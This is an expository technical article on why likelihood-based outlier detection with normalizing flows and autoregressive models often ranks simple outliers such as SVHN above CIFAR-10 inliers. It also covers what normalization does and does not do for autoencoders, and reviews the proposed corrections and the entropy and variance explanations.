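# Why likelihood-based outlier detection fails, and what normalization does for autoencoders

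## Outlier scores, probability densities and the normalization constraint

Outlier detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as earlier data. An input that does is an inlier, and one that does not is an outlier, also called an out-of-distribution input, anomaly or novelty. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) lists detecting unusual jet engine vibrations and computer network intrusions among the applications. Outlier detection is also useful in machine learning, because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size, even one quite unlike its training data, and that answer may well be wrong. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) treats such inputs as an important source of error in networks in routine industrial use, and tests a measure of novelty on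 a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines.

An ordinary classifier could separate inliers from outliers if it had plenty of examples of both, but usually there are no outliers to train on. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, point out that a classifier also needs enough kinds of outliers in training to cover whatever turns up later. The common setup therefore trains a model on inliers alone. The model gives each new input an outlier score, and a rule flags every input whose score passes a threshold. The threshold can also be set using inliers. If 5 percent of held-out inliers lie beyond it, the rate of false alarms will be about 5 percent. We can't tell from inliers alone how many outliers the rule will catch.

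### Two scores, two definitions

One classic outlier score is an input's likelihood, which is the probability density that a model assigns to it. The detector fits the model to the inliers, then flags new inputs with low likelihood. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing this rule. The density at a point is probability per unit volume, not a probability, so it can exceed one. For example, a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval.

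The other classic outlier score is reconstruction error, the distance between an input and an autoencoder's copy of it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its inputs. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) built a system called Hippo around such a network. They expected it to copy the class it was trained on accurately and everything else poorly, so a high error would suggest an outlier.

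Both scores depend on a definition of an outlier, and two definitions are in use. Steinwart and colleagues start from the idea that anomalies are not concentrated. They choose a threshold ρ > 0 and count an input x as anomalous when the density of the data at x is at most ρ. They also stress that a density exists only relative to a reference measure, a prior decision about how to measure volume, so the choice of measure defines the anomalies as much as ρ does. Many popular algorithms implicitly assume a uniform measure. Under that assumption, switching pixel brightness from a linear to a logarithmic scale changes the density of different images by different factors, so an image can cross the threshold even though the image itself is the same.

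Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, avoid the difficulty by setting ρ to zero. An outlier is then an input outside the support of the data distribution, the region where the density is above zero. An invertible change of coordinates cannot move a point into or out of the support. However, some distributions have no outliers under this definition. A Gaussian, for example, has positive density everywhere.

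In most experiments, researchers use a looser definition and count every image from a second dataset as an outlier. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, object that this is a different task. They argue that low density is a reasonable test of whether a single point is unusual, but that a second distribution may consist largely of points that are not unusual under the first. Yoon and colleagues reply in effect that the standard image datasets do lie outside each other's support, since a supervised classifier can separate two of them perfectly. This is good evidence, but a test on finite samples cannot show exactly where a support ends.

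### Datasets and the AUC

Outlier detection experiments often use three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 × 28 gray pixels, or 784 numbers (Michelucci, 2022, *An Introduction to Autoencoders*). CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds color crops of the digits on house fronts. Images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN measure 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Because the sizes match, a model trained on one can score the other without adjustment. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on CIFAR-10, score SVHN images together with CIFAR-10 images not used in training, and check how well the scores separate the two sets.

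The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of outliers flagged) against the false-positive rate (the share of inliers flagged) across all possible thresholds. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the area equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random inlier. Ties count as half. Suppose three inliers score 1, 2 and 3 and two outliers score 2.5 and 4. The outlier scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a random detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

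An AUC far below 0.5 is very different from random performance, though *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) groups all values at or below 0.5 as random performance or worse. With an AUC of 0.1, the inlier gets the higher outlier score in nine out of ten inlier-outlier pairs. The score separates the two groups well but has the wrong sign, and reversing it would give an AUC of 0.9. Kim and Yoon report an AUC below 0.1 for a likelihood model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. Someone who has only inliers cannot tell that the sign is wrong, and a reversed score would fail on any outliers that the original had ranked correctly.

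If outliers have density p_out and inliers have density p_in, ranking inputs by the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false-positive rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. Zhang and Wischik observe that Bishop's rule is the special case in which p_out is constant. Low likelihood is therefore the ideal score when outliers are spread evenly over the whole input space. Images spread that way look like television static, so this assumption does not fit outliers such as house numbers.

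### What normalization costs a model

A probability density must integrate to one over the whole input space. This normalization constraint is the basis for using likelihood as an outlier score. Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model to make the average logarithm of its density at the training points as high as possible. Without the constraint, this average would have no maximum, since the model could raise its values everywhere without limit. The best solution under the constraint, for an ideally flexible model, is the data distribution itself, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists.

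Take an input space of just four cells, A, B, C and D, with half the data in A, half in B and none in C or D. Suppose first that the score need not be normalized and that training only asks for high values on the data. A score of 1 in all four cells meets that demand perfectly. Nothing in the training objective distinguishes it from a score of 1 in A and B and 0 elsewhere, though it is useless for finding outliers. Now require the four values to sum to one. (The logarithms are natural ones.)

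| Model | A | B | C | D | Mean log-likelihood per datum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Most weight on C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | −1.204 |
| C and D emptied | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |

Any probability the model assigns to C and D is unavailable to A and B. Setting the probability of C and D to zero raises the log-likelihood from −1.386 to −0.693, so maximum likelihood favors lowering their probability even though no data fell in either cell.

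The model in the middle row satisfies the normalization constraint and fits the data better than the even spread, yet it ranks the outlier cell C above both inlier cells. Normalization prevents a model from giving every input a high score, but it does not determine which inputs get low scores. More training would fix the ranking in the toy case, because the model can set each cell separately. Real models cannot set each input separately, and it would not help if they could. Duarte and colleagues point out that an unrestrained, fully flexible model ends up putting all its probability on the exact training examples, which leaves none for new inliers. A useful model has to spread some density over inputs it never trained on, and which inputs receive it depends on the model's structure as well as on the data.

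It is often convenient to write a density in terms of an energy, a number E(x) for each input that is low where the density is high:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

This is the Gibbs form, which comes from statistical physics. The temperature T controls how sharply the density peaks, with higher values making it flatter. Z is the normalization constant, or partition function, defined as the integral of exp(−E(x)/T) over all inputs. Dividing by Z makes the density integrate to one. Any energy function defines a valid density as long as Z is finite.

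In the four-cell example, let A and B have energy 0, give C and D a common energy e, and set T to 1. The log-likelihood per datum is then −log(2 + 2exp(−e)). At e = 0, the probability is spread evenly and the log-likelihood is −1.386. It rises to −1.006 at e = 1 and −0.700 at e = 5. The energies of A and B stay at 0, but their likelihood rises because Z shrinks. Raising e from 5 to infinity, which empties C and D completely, adds only another 0.007. According to *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, an outlier outside the support should in principle get a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Detection only requires outliers to score below inliers, but once a region holds little probability, maximum likelihood gains little from removing the rest.

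### Models that compute a density

Z is hard to compute for real images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible gray levels, so a direct sum over all possible images of that size would have 256^784 terms, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Several families of models are designed to avoid computing Z.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. The probabilities for each pixel sum to one over its possible values, so the products sum to one over all possible images. A normalizing flow passes inputs through a chain of invertible steps so that the outputs follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of an input is the Gaussian density at its output times a factor for how much the steps stretch or squeeze volume at that input. Both kinds of model therefore have exactly normalized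 densities that can be computed for any input.

A variational autoencoder generates data by drawing a short random code, decoding it and adding noise. Its density is also normalized, but evaluating it means averaging over all possible codes, which is intractable. Researchers therefore train the model on a lower bound to the log-likelihood and usually report that bound, which can be far below the true value.

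### Autoencoders and the missing constraint

A plain autoencoder has no probability density or normalization constraint. It consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into something of the input's size. The space of possible lists is called the latent space. If it has fewer dimensions than the input, it forms a bottleneck, and the network cannot pass everything through. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error over the inliers, where the error is usually the squared distance between input and output.

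Michelucci trained small autoencoders on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and varied the size of the bottleneck. With 16 latent dimensions the reconstructed digits were mostly legible, and with 64 they were much better. With only eight, a 4 was reconstructed as a 9 and a 2 as something closer to a 3, so a bottleneck that is too narrow distorts inliers. Duarte and colleagues highlight a weakness of the method when the bottleneck is wide. With enough latent dimensions and flexible networks, the autoencoder can become the identity map, which copies any input without error, whether inlier or outlier. They conclude that the size of the latent space needs tuning. Tuning it to the outliers requires examples of them.

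The identity map gives every input the same score, like the four-cell example that scores 1 everywhere. Its reconstruction error is zero on the training data, which is all that training measures, and zero on everything else. Yoon and colleagues emphasize that reconstruction error is not a likelihood, and that minimizing it on the data does not maximize a likelihood. Reconstruction error has no fixed total, so lowering it in one region does not require raising it in another. Their normalized autoencoder uses reconstruction error as the energy in the Gibbs form, which defines a density that must total one.

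The failures of the two classic scores therefore need separate explanations. Autoencoder training does not penalize low error on outliers, so the question is why the bottleneck so often fails to prevent it. In a flow or an autoregressive model, density placed on outliers leaves less for the training data, so training discourages it. Yet the CIFAR-10 model with an AUC below 0.1 was a flow, with an exactly normalized density.

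## Experiments in which normalized models prefer outliers

The best-known demonstration of this reversal is in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and then computed the likelihood of test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The house numbers in SVHN scored higher than the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, contrary to what the researchers expected, since the training data contained no house numbers. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently found the same thing that year.

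The figures are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood, divided by its number of pixel values. Lower values mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical SVHN house number had about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was higher, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images.

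Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing, needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing pictures and only 1.833 for MNIST digits. Glow also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its training data when it was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet, a large, varied collection of photographs. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST.

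The reversal disappears when the datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN's house numbers, as the classic rule requires. It encodes held-out SVHN images at 2.057 bits per dimension, only 0.33 fewer than Glow trained solely on CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues then checked several simple possible causes. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting values left the gap almost unchanged. The volume factor in the flow's density seemed a more likely cause, because it was much higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, while the Gaussian density was slightly lower, as it should be. They therefore trained a version of Glow whose volume factor is the same for every input and so cannot affect the ranking, but SVHN still had the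 higher likelihood.

Two further results hinted at what drives the likelihood. A uniformly gray image needed 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, while random pixels needed 15.773. Moving the pixels of real images toward middle gray also raised the images' likelihood, as a second-order approximation of the log-likelihood predicts.

The problem persists in newer models. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous normalizing flow, which turns noise into images by following a learned velocity field. Its likelihood had an AUC of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, and 0.980 with the roles swapped. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent image generator, can also fail badly at outlier detection.

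### Simple images and compressed size

The gray image suggests that plain images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested this idea on twelve image datasets, using Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. When trained on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ gave an average negative log-likelihood of 0.25 bits per dimension for images of a single random color, 0.55 for MNIST, 1.19 for SVHN, 2.21 for CIFAR-10 itself and 8.22 for random noise.

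The measure of complexity was each image's size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. Noise and single-color images widen the range of both quantities, which tends to inflate a correlation. But compressed size alone, used as an outlier score, had an AUC of 0.077 against SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 of Glow's likelihood.

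They also tried to vary complexity alone. Starting from noise, they averaged the pixels within larger and larger blocks until each image had a single color, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. But averaging also pulls pixels toward middle gray, which can raise the likelihood by itself. Their two synthetic datasets offer a cleaner comparison. Pixels in the noise images and in the single-color images follow the same uniform distribution, and the only difference is whether neighboring pixels match. That difference lowers the average negative log-likelihood from 8.22 bits for the noise images to 0.25 for the single-color images.

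Bomatter and colleagues found similar evidence by using corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 test images as outliers, which keeps the subject of each picture fixed. The AUC of the likelihood was 1.00 for added Gaussian noise but 0.20 for Gaussian blur, so blurred images usually got higher likelihoods than unaltered ones. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds the same tendency in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Their likelihood bounds also depend strongly on image complexity.

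Complexity does not explain everything. Photographs of traffic signs usually compress to smaller sizes than CIFAR-10 images, yet Glow tends to give them lower likelihood, with an AUC of 0.609. The model has evidently learned something specific to CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues tried to isolate it with the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

where d is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension. An image gets a high outlier score if the model needs many bits for it compared with a general-purpose compressor. With Glow and the FLIF image format, the AUC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs. The choice of compressor matters: the figure for SVHN was 0.787 with the older PNG format.

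All of those models learned from CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST. Bomatter and colleagues applied the correction, using PNG, to flows trained on three datasets:

| Inliers | Outliers | AUC, likelihood | AUC, corrected for compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
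| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction helped only the CIFAR-10 model. It weakened detectors that already worked on SVHN, and it reversed a usable ranking of CIFAR-10 when CelebA was the inlier set.

### Dividing by a background model

A code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−n, so a compressor acts as a probability model, and S(x) compares two likelihoods. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already made such a comparison in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using a second model learned from data. They assumed that an input mixes a background, such as the black area around a digit, with content specific to the training set. They trained one PixelCNN++ on the inliers and another on copies with randomly chosen pixel values replaced. Replacing pixels destroys much of the specific content but leaves general statistics intact. The score is the log-likelihood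 under the first model minus the log-likelihood under the second, and low values suggest an outlier. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

In the FashionMNIST model, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood, and MNIST digits have large black backgrounds. Taking the ratio raised the AUC against MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994, and the AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.930. Because the two networks have the same architecture, the improvement suggests that the background is a large part of the problem. However, the researchers used other outlier sets, such as grayscale versions of CIFAR-10, to choose the amount of damage. They report that simulated outliers can also be used.

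Ren and colleagues also tested DNA. They trained a network to predict each letter from the preceding ones in 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The outliers were fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood had an AUC of 0.626, which is weak but better than chance. It depended heavily on the share of letters that are G or C, a general statistic that is little help in telling whether a class is new. The likelihood ratio raised the AUC to 0.755.

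Both corrections fit the Neyman–Pearson lemma because they replace the uniform outlier distribution that the classic rule assumes with a compressor or a background model. They should therefore help more when the replacement closely resembles the real outliers, but nobody knows in advance how close it is.

A third correction, WAIC, has proved hard to reproduce. It averages the log-likelihood over several models and subtracts its variance, on the theory that models disagree about outliers. Choi and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but Bomatter and colleagues followed the published procedure with five of their flows and got 0.332.

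### What flows learn about pixels

These corrections change the score but not the model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined how the model works internally. They start with a short proof that the training objective does not determine which outliers score high. For any bounded density, sufficiently small balls around the training points hold at most half of the probability. The rest can be moved into tiny balls around any finite set of outliers, making the density there arbitrarily high. The new density still integrates to one, and the training likelihood is unchanged because the density at the training points stays the same.

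This construction assigns no density to new inliers, so a held-out test set would reveal the problem. Real flows assign about the same likelihood to training and test images. Still, the proof shows that many normalized densities fit the training data equally well. The model's inductive bias, meaning the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure, determines which one it learns.

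For flows such as Glow and its predecessor RealNVP, much of that bias lies in the coupling layers. Each layer splits the pixels into two groups and leaves the first unchanged. From the first group, a network computes a shift t and a scale s for each pixel x in the second group, and the layer outputs

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The scale s adds to the log-likelihood, so training favors large values. But a large scale also magnifies the output, and the Gaussian at the end of the flow penalizes large outputs. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood overall only if −t predicts x well, which leaves a small remainder to magnify. In a simplified case with one layer and a remainder of size e, the best scale is exp(s) = 1/e, and halving e adds exactly one bit to the log-likelihood of that pixel. If this held for every pixel, SVHN's advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension would mean prediction errors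 about half as large as on CIFAR-10.

In the standard design, the two groups alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so a layer can predict each pixel from its immediate neighbors. A rule such as "a pixel surrounded by black is black" works on both clothing and digits. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the layers' predictions and found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits well. This gives a mechanism for the complexity correlation, since plain images have the most predictable pixels.

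When they split images into top and bottom halves instead, the first layer predicted poorly, but later layers predicted almost perfectly, even on digits. A network trained on clothing could not predict half of a digit from the other half alone. Their explanation is that the first layer encodes information about one half of the image in the other, and the next layer recovers it.

They then changed the architecture to block both shortcuts. Adding a narrow bottleneck to the prediction network was enough to give FashionMNIST a higher likelihood than MNIST, and narrowing it further lowered MNIST's likelihood but left FashionMNIST's unchanged. On CelebA, the same change narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood. All of these flows are exactly normalized, so the changes in ranking come from the architecture.

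Another experiment showed that standard flows are flexible enough to separate the datasets. The researchers trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, and it separated the two clearly. But training against CelebA outliers did not carry over to SVHN, which was not used in this training and still got likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10.

Outlier detection also depends on the input representation. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. On these features, RealNVP's AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.733, compared with 0.060 on pixels, and its AUCs for the other pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA were close to 1. Much of this improvement comes from the classifier, because its features already encode what a picture shows.

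The same reservation applies to Kim and Yoon's method, which perturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of inliers. The method restored the expected ranking even when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image. In that case, the information about which inputs are outliers must come from the measure of resemblance.

### Tabular data

Most of this evidence comes from images. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested RealNVP on two tabular physics datasets, with 15 and 50 features, and it usually assigned outliers lower likelihoods than inliers, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.88. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) extended the test to all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark. They trained NICE, an early, simple flow, on half of the inliers in each dataset,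 tested it on the remaining inliers and all the anomalies, and compared it with 13 other detectors.

They argue that a low AUC may only mean that a dataset is hard, so they define the "counterintuitive phenomenon" relative to the other detectors. It occurs when two conditions hold:

- The share of other detectors that beat the flow exceeds a threshold β.
- Every detector that beats the flow does so by an AUC margin of more than γ.

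They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and values of γ from 0.3 to 0.6. No dataset met the definition under any combination.

The second condition is demanding, because one detector that barely beats the flow is enough to rule a dataset out. The result does not depend on this condition, however, since the largest margin by which any detector beat the flow on any dataset was 0.166. The definition also differs from reversal, because a flow with an AUC of 0.1 would not count if its competitors did equally badly. A count of AUCs below 0.5 is more relevant to normalization. The flow's AUC was below 0.5 on one of the 47 datasets, yeast, where it was 0.465 and eight of the 13 other detectors also fell below 0.5.

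The flow had the highest average AUC of all the methods over the 47 datasets, at 0.858, and the runner-up had 0.836. The absolute figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUC on these same datasets. Plain likelihood also did better than the typicality test, which *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) had proposed as a remedy for the reversal.

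Kim and colleagues give two reasons why tables differ from images. One is that tables usually have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They prove that, under certain conditions on entropy, the potential size of a reversal grows with dimension. To test this, they reduced images to fewer statistically independent components. With CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) as inliers and SVHN as outliers, reducing the number of components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUC from 0.084 to 0.349. With the roles swapped, the AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.862.

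Both values moved toward 0.5, which would also happen if discarding components made the two datasets harder to tell apart. The experiment fits their theory but does not rule out this simpler explanation. High dimension is also not sufficient for a reversal, since the flow's AUC was 0.875 on InternetAds, one of their datasets, which has 1,555 features.

The other reason is correlation between features. Kim and colleagues estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. Strong correlation makes this ratio small. The ratio was at most 2 percent for four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and between 39 and 81 percent for four tabular examples. This agrees with the account of neighboring pixels, because a table column usually has no neighbor that nearly repeats it. But the image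 and tabular datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to correlation.

Reversals are rare in tabular data, which limits how far the image results generalize, but normalization still does not reliably prevent them. RealNVP's density integrates to one in every experiment, but the model ranked outliers correctly on the physics data and on EfficientNet features, and backwards on the pixels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The direction of the ranking therefore depended on the data and the architecture.

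## Mathematical explanations of high density on outliers

Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model of the inliers would rank outliers as badly as trained models do. Some argue that it would, because an input can have high density and still be extremely rare, and because density depends on how we measure volume. Others reply that the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at an image of a house number, so a model that assigns high density there must have learned the distribution wrongly. The two views have led to different corrections.

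### High density with almost no probability

A density gives a probability only when multiplied by a volume. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it peaks at the center. The squared distance of a random draw from the center is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values, each of which averages one. A typical draw therefore lies about √3,072, or 55.4, from the center, and its log density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the center. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

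Draws from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions almost never land near the center, even though the density is highest there. The volume at distance r from the center grows as r^3,071, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 55.4. Nearly all draws lie between 53 and 58 from the center, and the chance that one lands within half the typical distance is below 10^−424. An outlier at the center would therefore have a higher likelihood than every inlier, even under a perfect model.

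Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that deep generative models behave in the same way. Their flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like the house numbers to which it assigns high density. They proposed testing whether inputs belong to the typical set instead of whether they have high density. The entropy H of a density p is the average of −log p(x) over draws from p, and a sequence of N independent draws is typical if its average of −log p(x) is within ε of H. As N grows, the probability that a sequence drawn from p is typical approaches 1.

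A single Gaussian draw in 3,072 dimensions acts like a long sequence of independent draws, because its coordinates are independent. It is typical if |3,072 − ‖x‖²|/2 is at most ε, so typical draws lie in a thin shell around the center. The pixels of an image are not independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the known proofs of this kind of concentration cover special classes of distributions that leave out many practical cases.

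The typicality test computes the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of inputs and takes the absolute difference from the training-set average. The threshold comes from drawing many batches of the same size from held-out inliers. Unlike the classic rule, the test flags batches with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of SVHN pairs and every SVHN batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. Batches make the task much easier because averaging narrows the spread of likelihoods, but using them requires knowing that all the inputs in a batch come from the same source.

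The test fails when outliers have likelihoods similar to those of the training data. A PixelCNN trained on clothing images gave almost the same likelihoods to NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and the test flagged only about 1 percent of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images per batch. Glow had a similar problem when trained on the faces in CelebA. CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to that of the training faces than held-out faces did.

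Wang and colleagues tested a two-sided rule on single images, flagging any image whose likelihood is far from the inlier median. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the rule raised the AUC for SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered the AUC for CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77. It helps when outliers get higher likelihoods than inliers, but hurts when they get lower ones, because it also flags inliers with high likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images ranked as most outlying by typicality in a mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

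### Entropy

A second explanation compares the entropies of inliers and outliers. Let P be the inlier distribution, Q the outlier distribution and p the model's density. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖p) is the average of log P(x) − log p(x) over draws from P. It is zero for a perfect model and positive otherwise. The first part of that average is −H(P), so

E_P[log p] = −H(P) − KL(P‖p)

The same steps for Q give E_Q[log p] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

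E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The classic rule needs the left side to be positive. A good model makes KL(P‖p) small, and KL(Q‖p) helps because it is never negative. But if the outliers have much lower entropy than the inliers, H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can outweigh KL(Q‖p). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) proposed this explanation for why simple datasets get such high likelihoods in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*.

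An example with two Gaussians shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the inlier distribution P is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the outlier distribution Q is a Gaussian with the same center and half the variance in every direction, and the model is perfect, so p = P. The entropy of Q is 1,065 nats lower than that of P, while KL(Q‖p) is 297 nats. The outliers therefore have an average log-likelihood 768 nats higher than the inliers.

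The average gap in log-likelihood does not determine how individual inputs rank, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound from Chebyshev's inequality. If the average gap is μ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods sum to σ², a random outlier has a higher likelihood than a random inlier with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, σ² is 1,920, so the AUC is below 0.004 even though the model has no error.

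The typicality test would detect these outliers, because 768 nats is about 20 times the standard deviation of the inliers' log-likelihood. It would not detect outliers with variance 0.5 in half of the coordinates and 1.5 in the other half, because their average log-likelihood equals that of the inliers. The test's general weakness, according to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, is that it accounts for the entropy of the inliers but not that of the incoming data.

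The decomposition is an identity, so it holds whatever the cause of a reversal. Showing that entropy is responsible would require measuring the terms, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave to later work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Entropy is also a property of a distribution, not of a single test image, so an image's compressed size is only a proxy for it.

### Variance and curvature

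Nalisnick and colleagues had reached a related result by approximating the log-likelihood with a quadratic around a point x₀. If inliers and outliers share the mean x₀ and have covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q, then

E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

The matrix ∇² log p(x₀) describes the curvature of the log density. When the curvature is negative in every direction, as at the top of a hill, data that cluster more tightly around the mean get higher likelihood. For a Gaussian model the formula is exact, and in the example above it gives ½ × 3,072 × ½ = 768 nats, the same as before.

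For the version of Glow with a constant volume factor, the formula simplifies so that only the variance of each pixel value matters. Summed over all pixels, the variances in the three color channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Because SVHN has lower variance in every channel, the formula predicts that it will get higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. This fits the finding that the gap persisted throughout training and across five models. The formula also predicts the order of the likelihoods under a model trained on ImageNet, the dataset with the highest variance.

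Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, since real images lie far from the mean. But a simpler model supports the basic idea. Wang and colleagues fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of the inlier set, and its likelihood had an AUC against SVHN of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for CelebA. The means and covariances of the pixels are therefore enough to produce a reversal, even without a deep network.

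PixelCNN++ assigned higher likelihood to Serrà and colleagues' single-color images than to their noise images. Pixel variance alone cannot explain this, since both sets have the same variance at every pixel. The sets do differ in entropy. With 256 levels per value, a random noise image has 24,576 bits of entropy, and a random single-color image has 24.

### Raising the entropy of outliers

If low entropy is the problem, adding noise to the outliers should help. Kim and Yoon proved that when Gaussian noise of variance σ² turns Q into a new distribution, the average log-likelihood of the inliers exceeds that of the noisy outliers by at least

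(d/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p)

where d is the number of dimensions. The bound rises with σ. They then added noise to SVHN images but not to the inliers, and Glow's AUC came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, or 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels.

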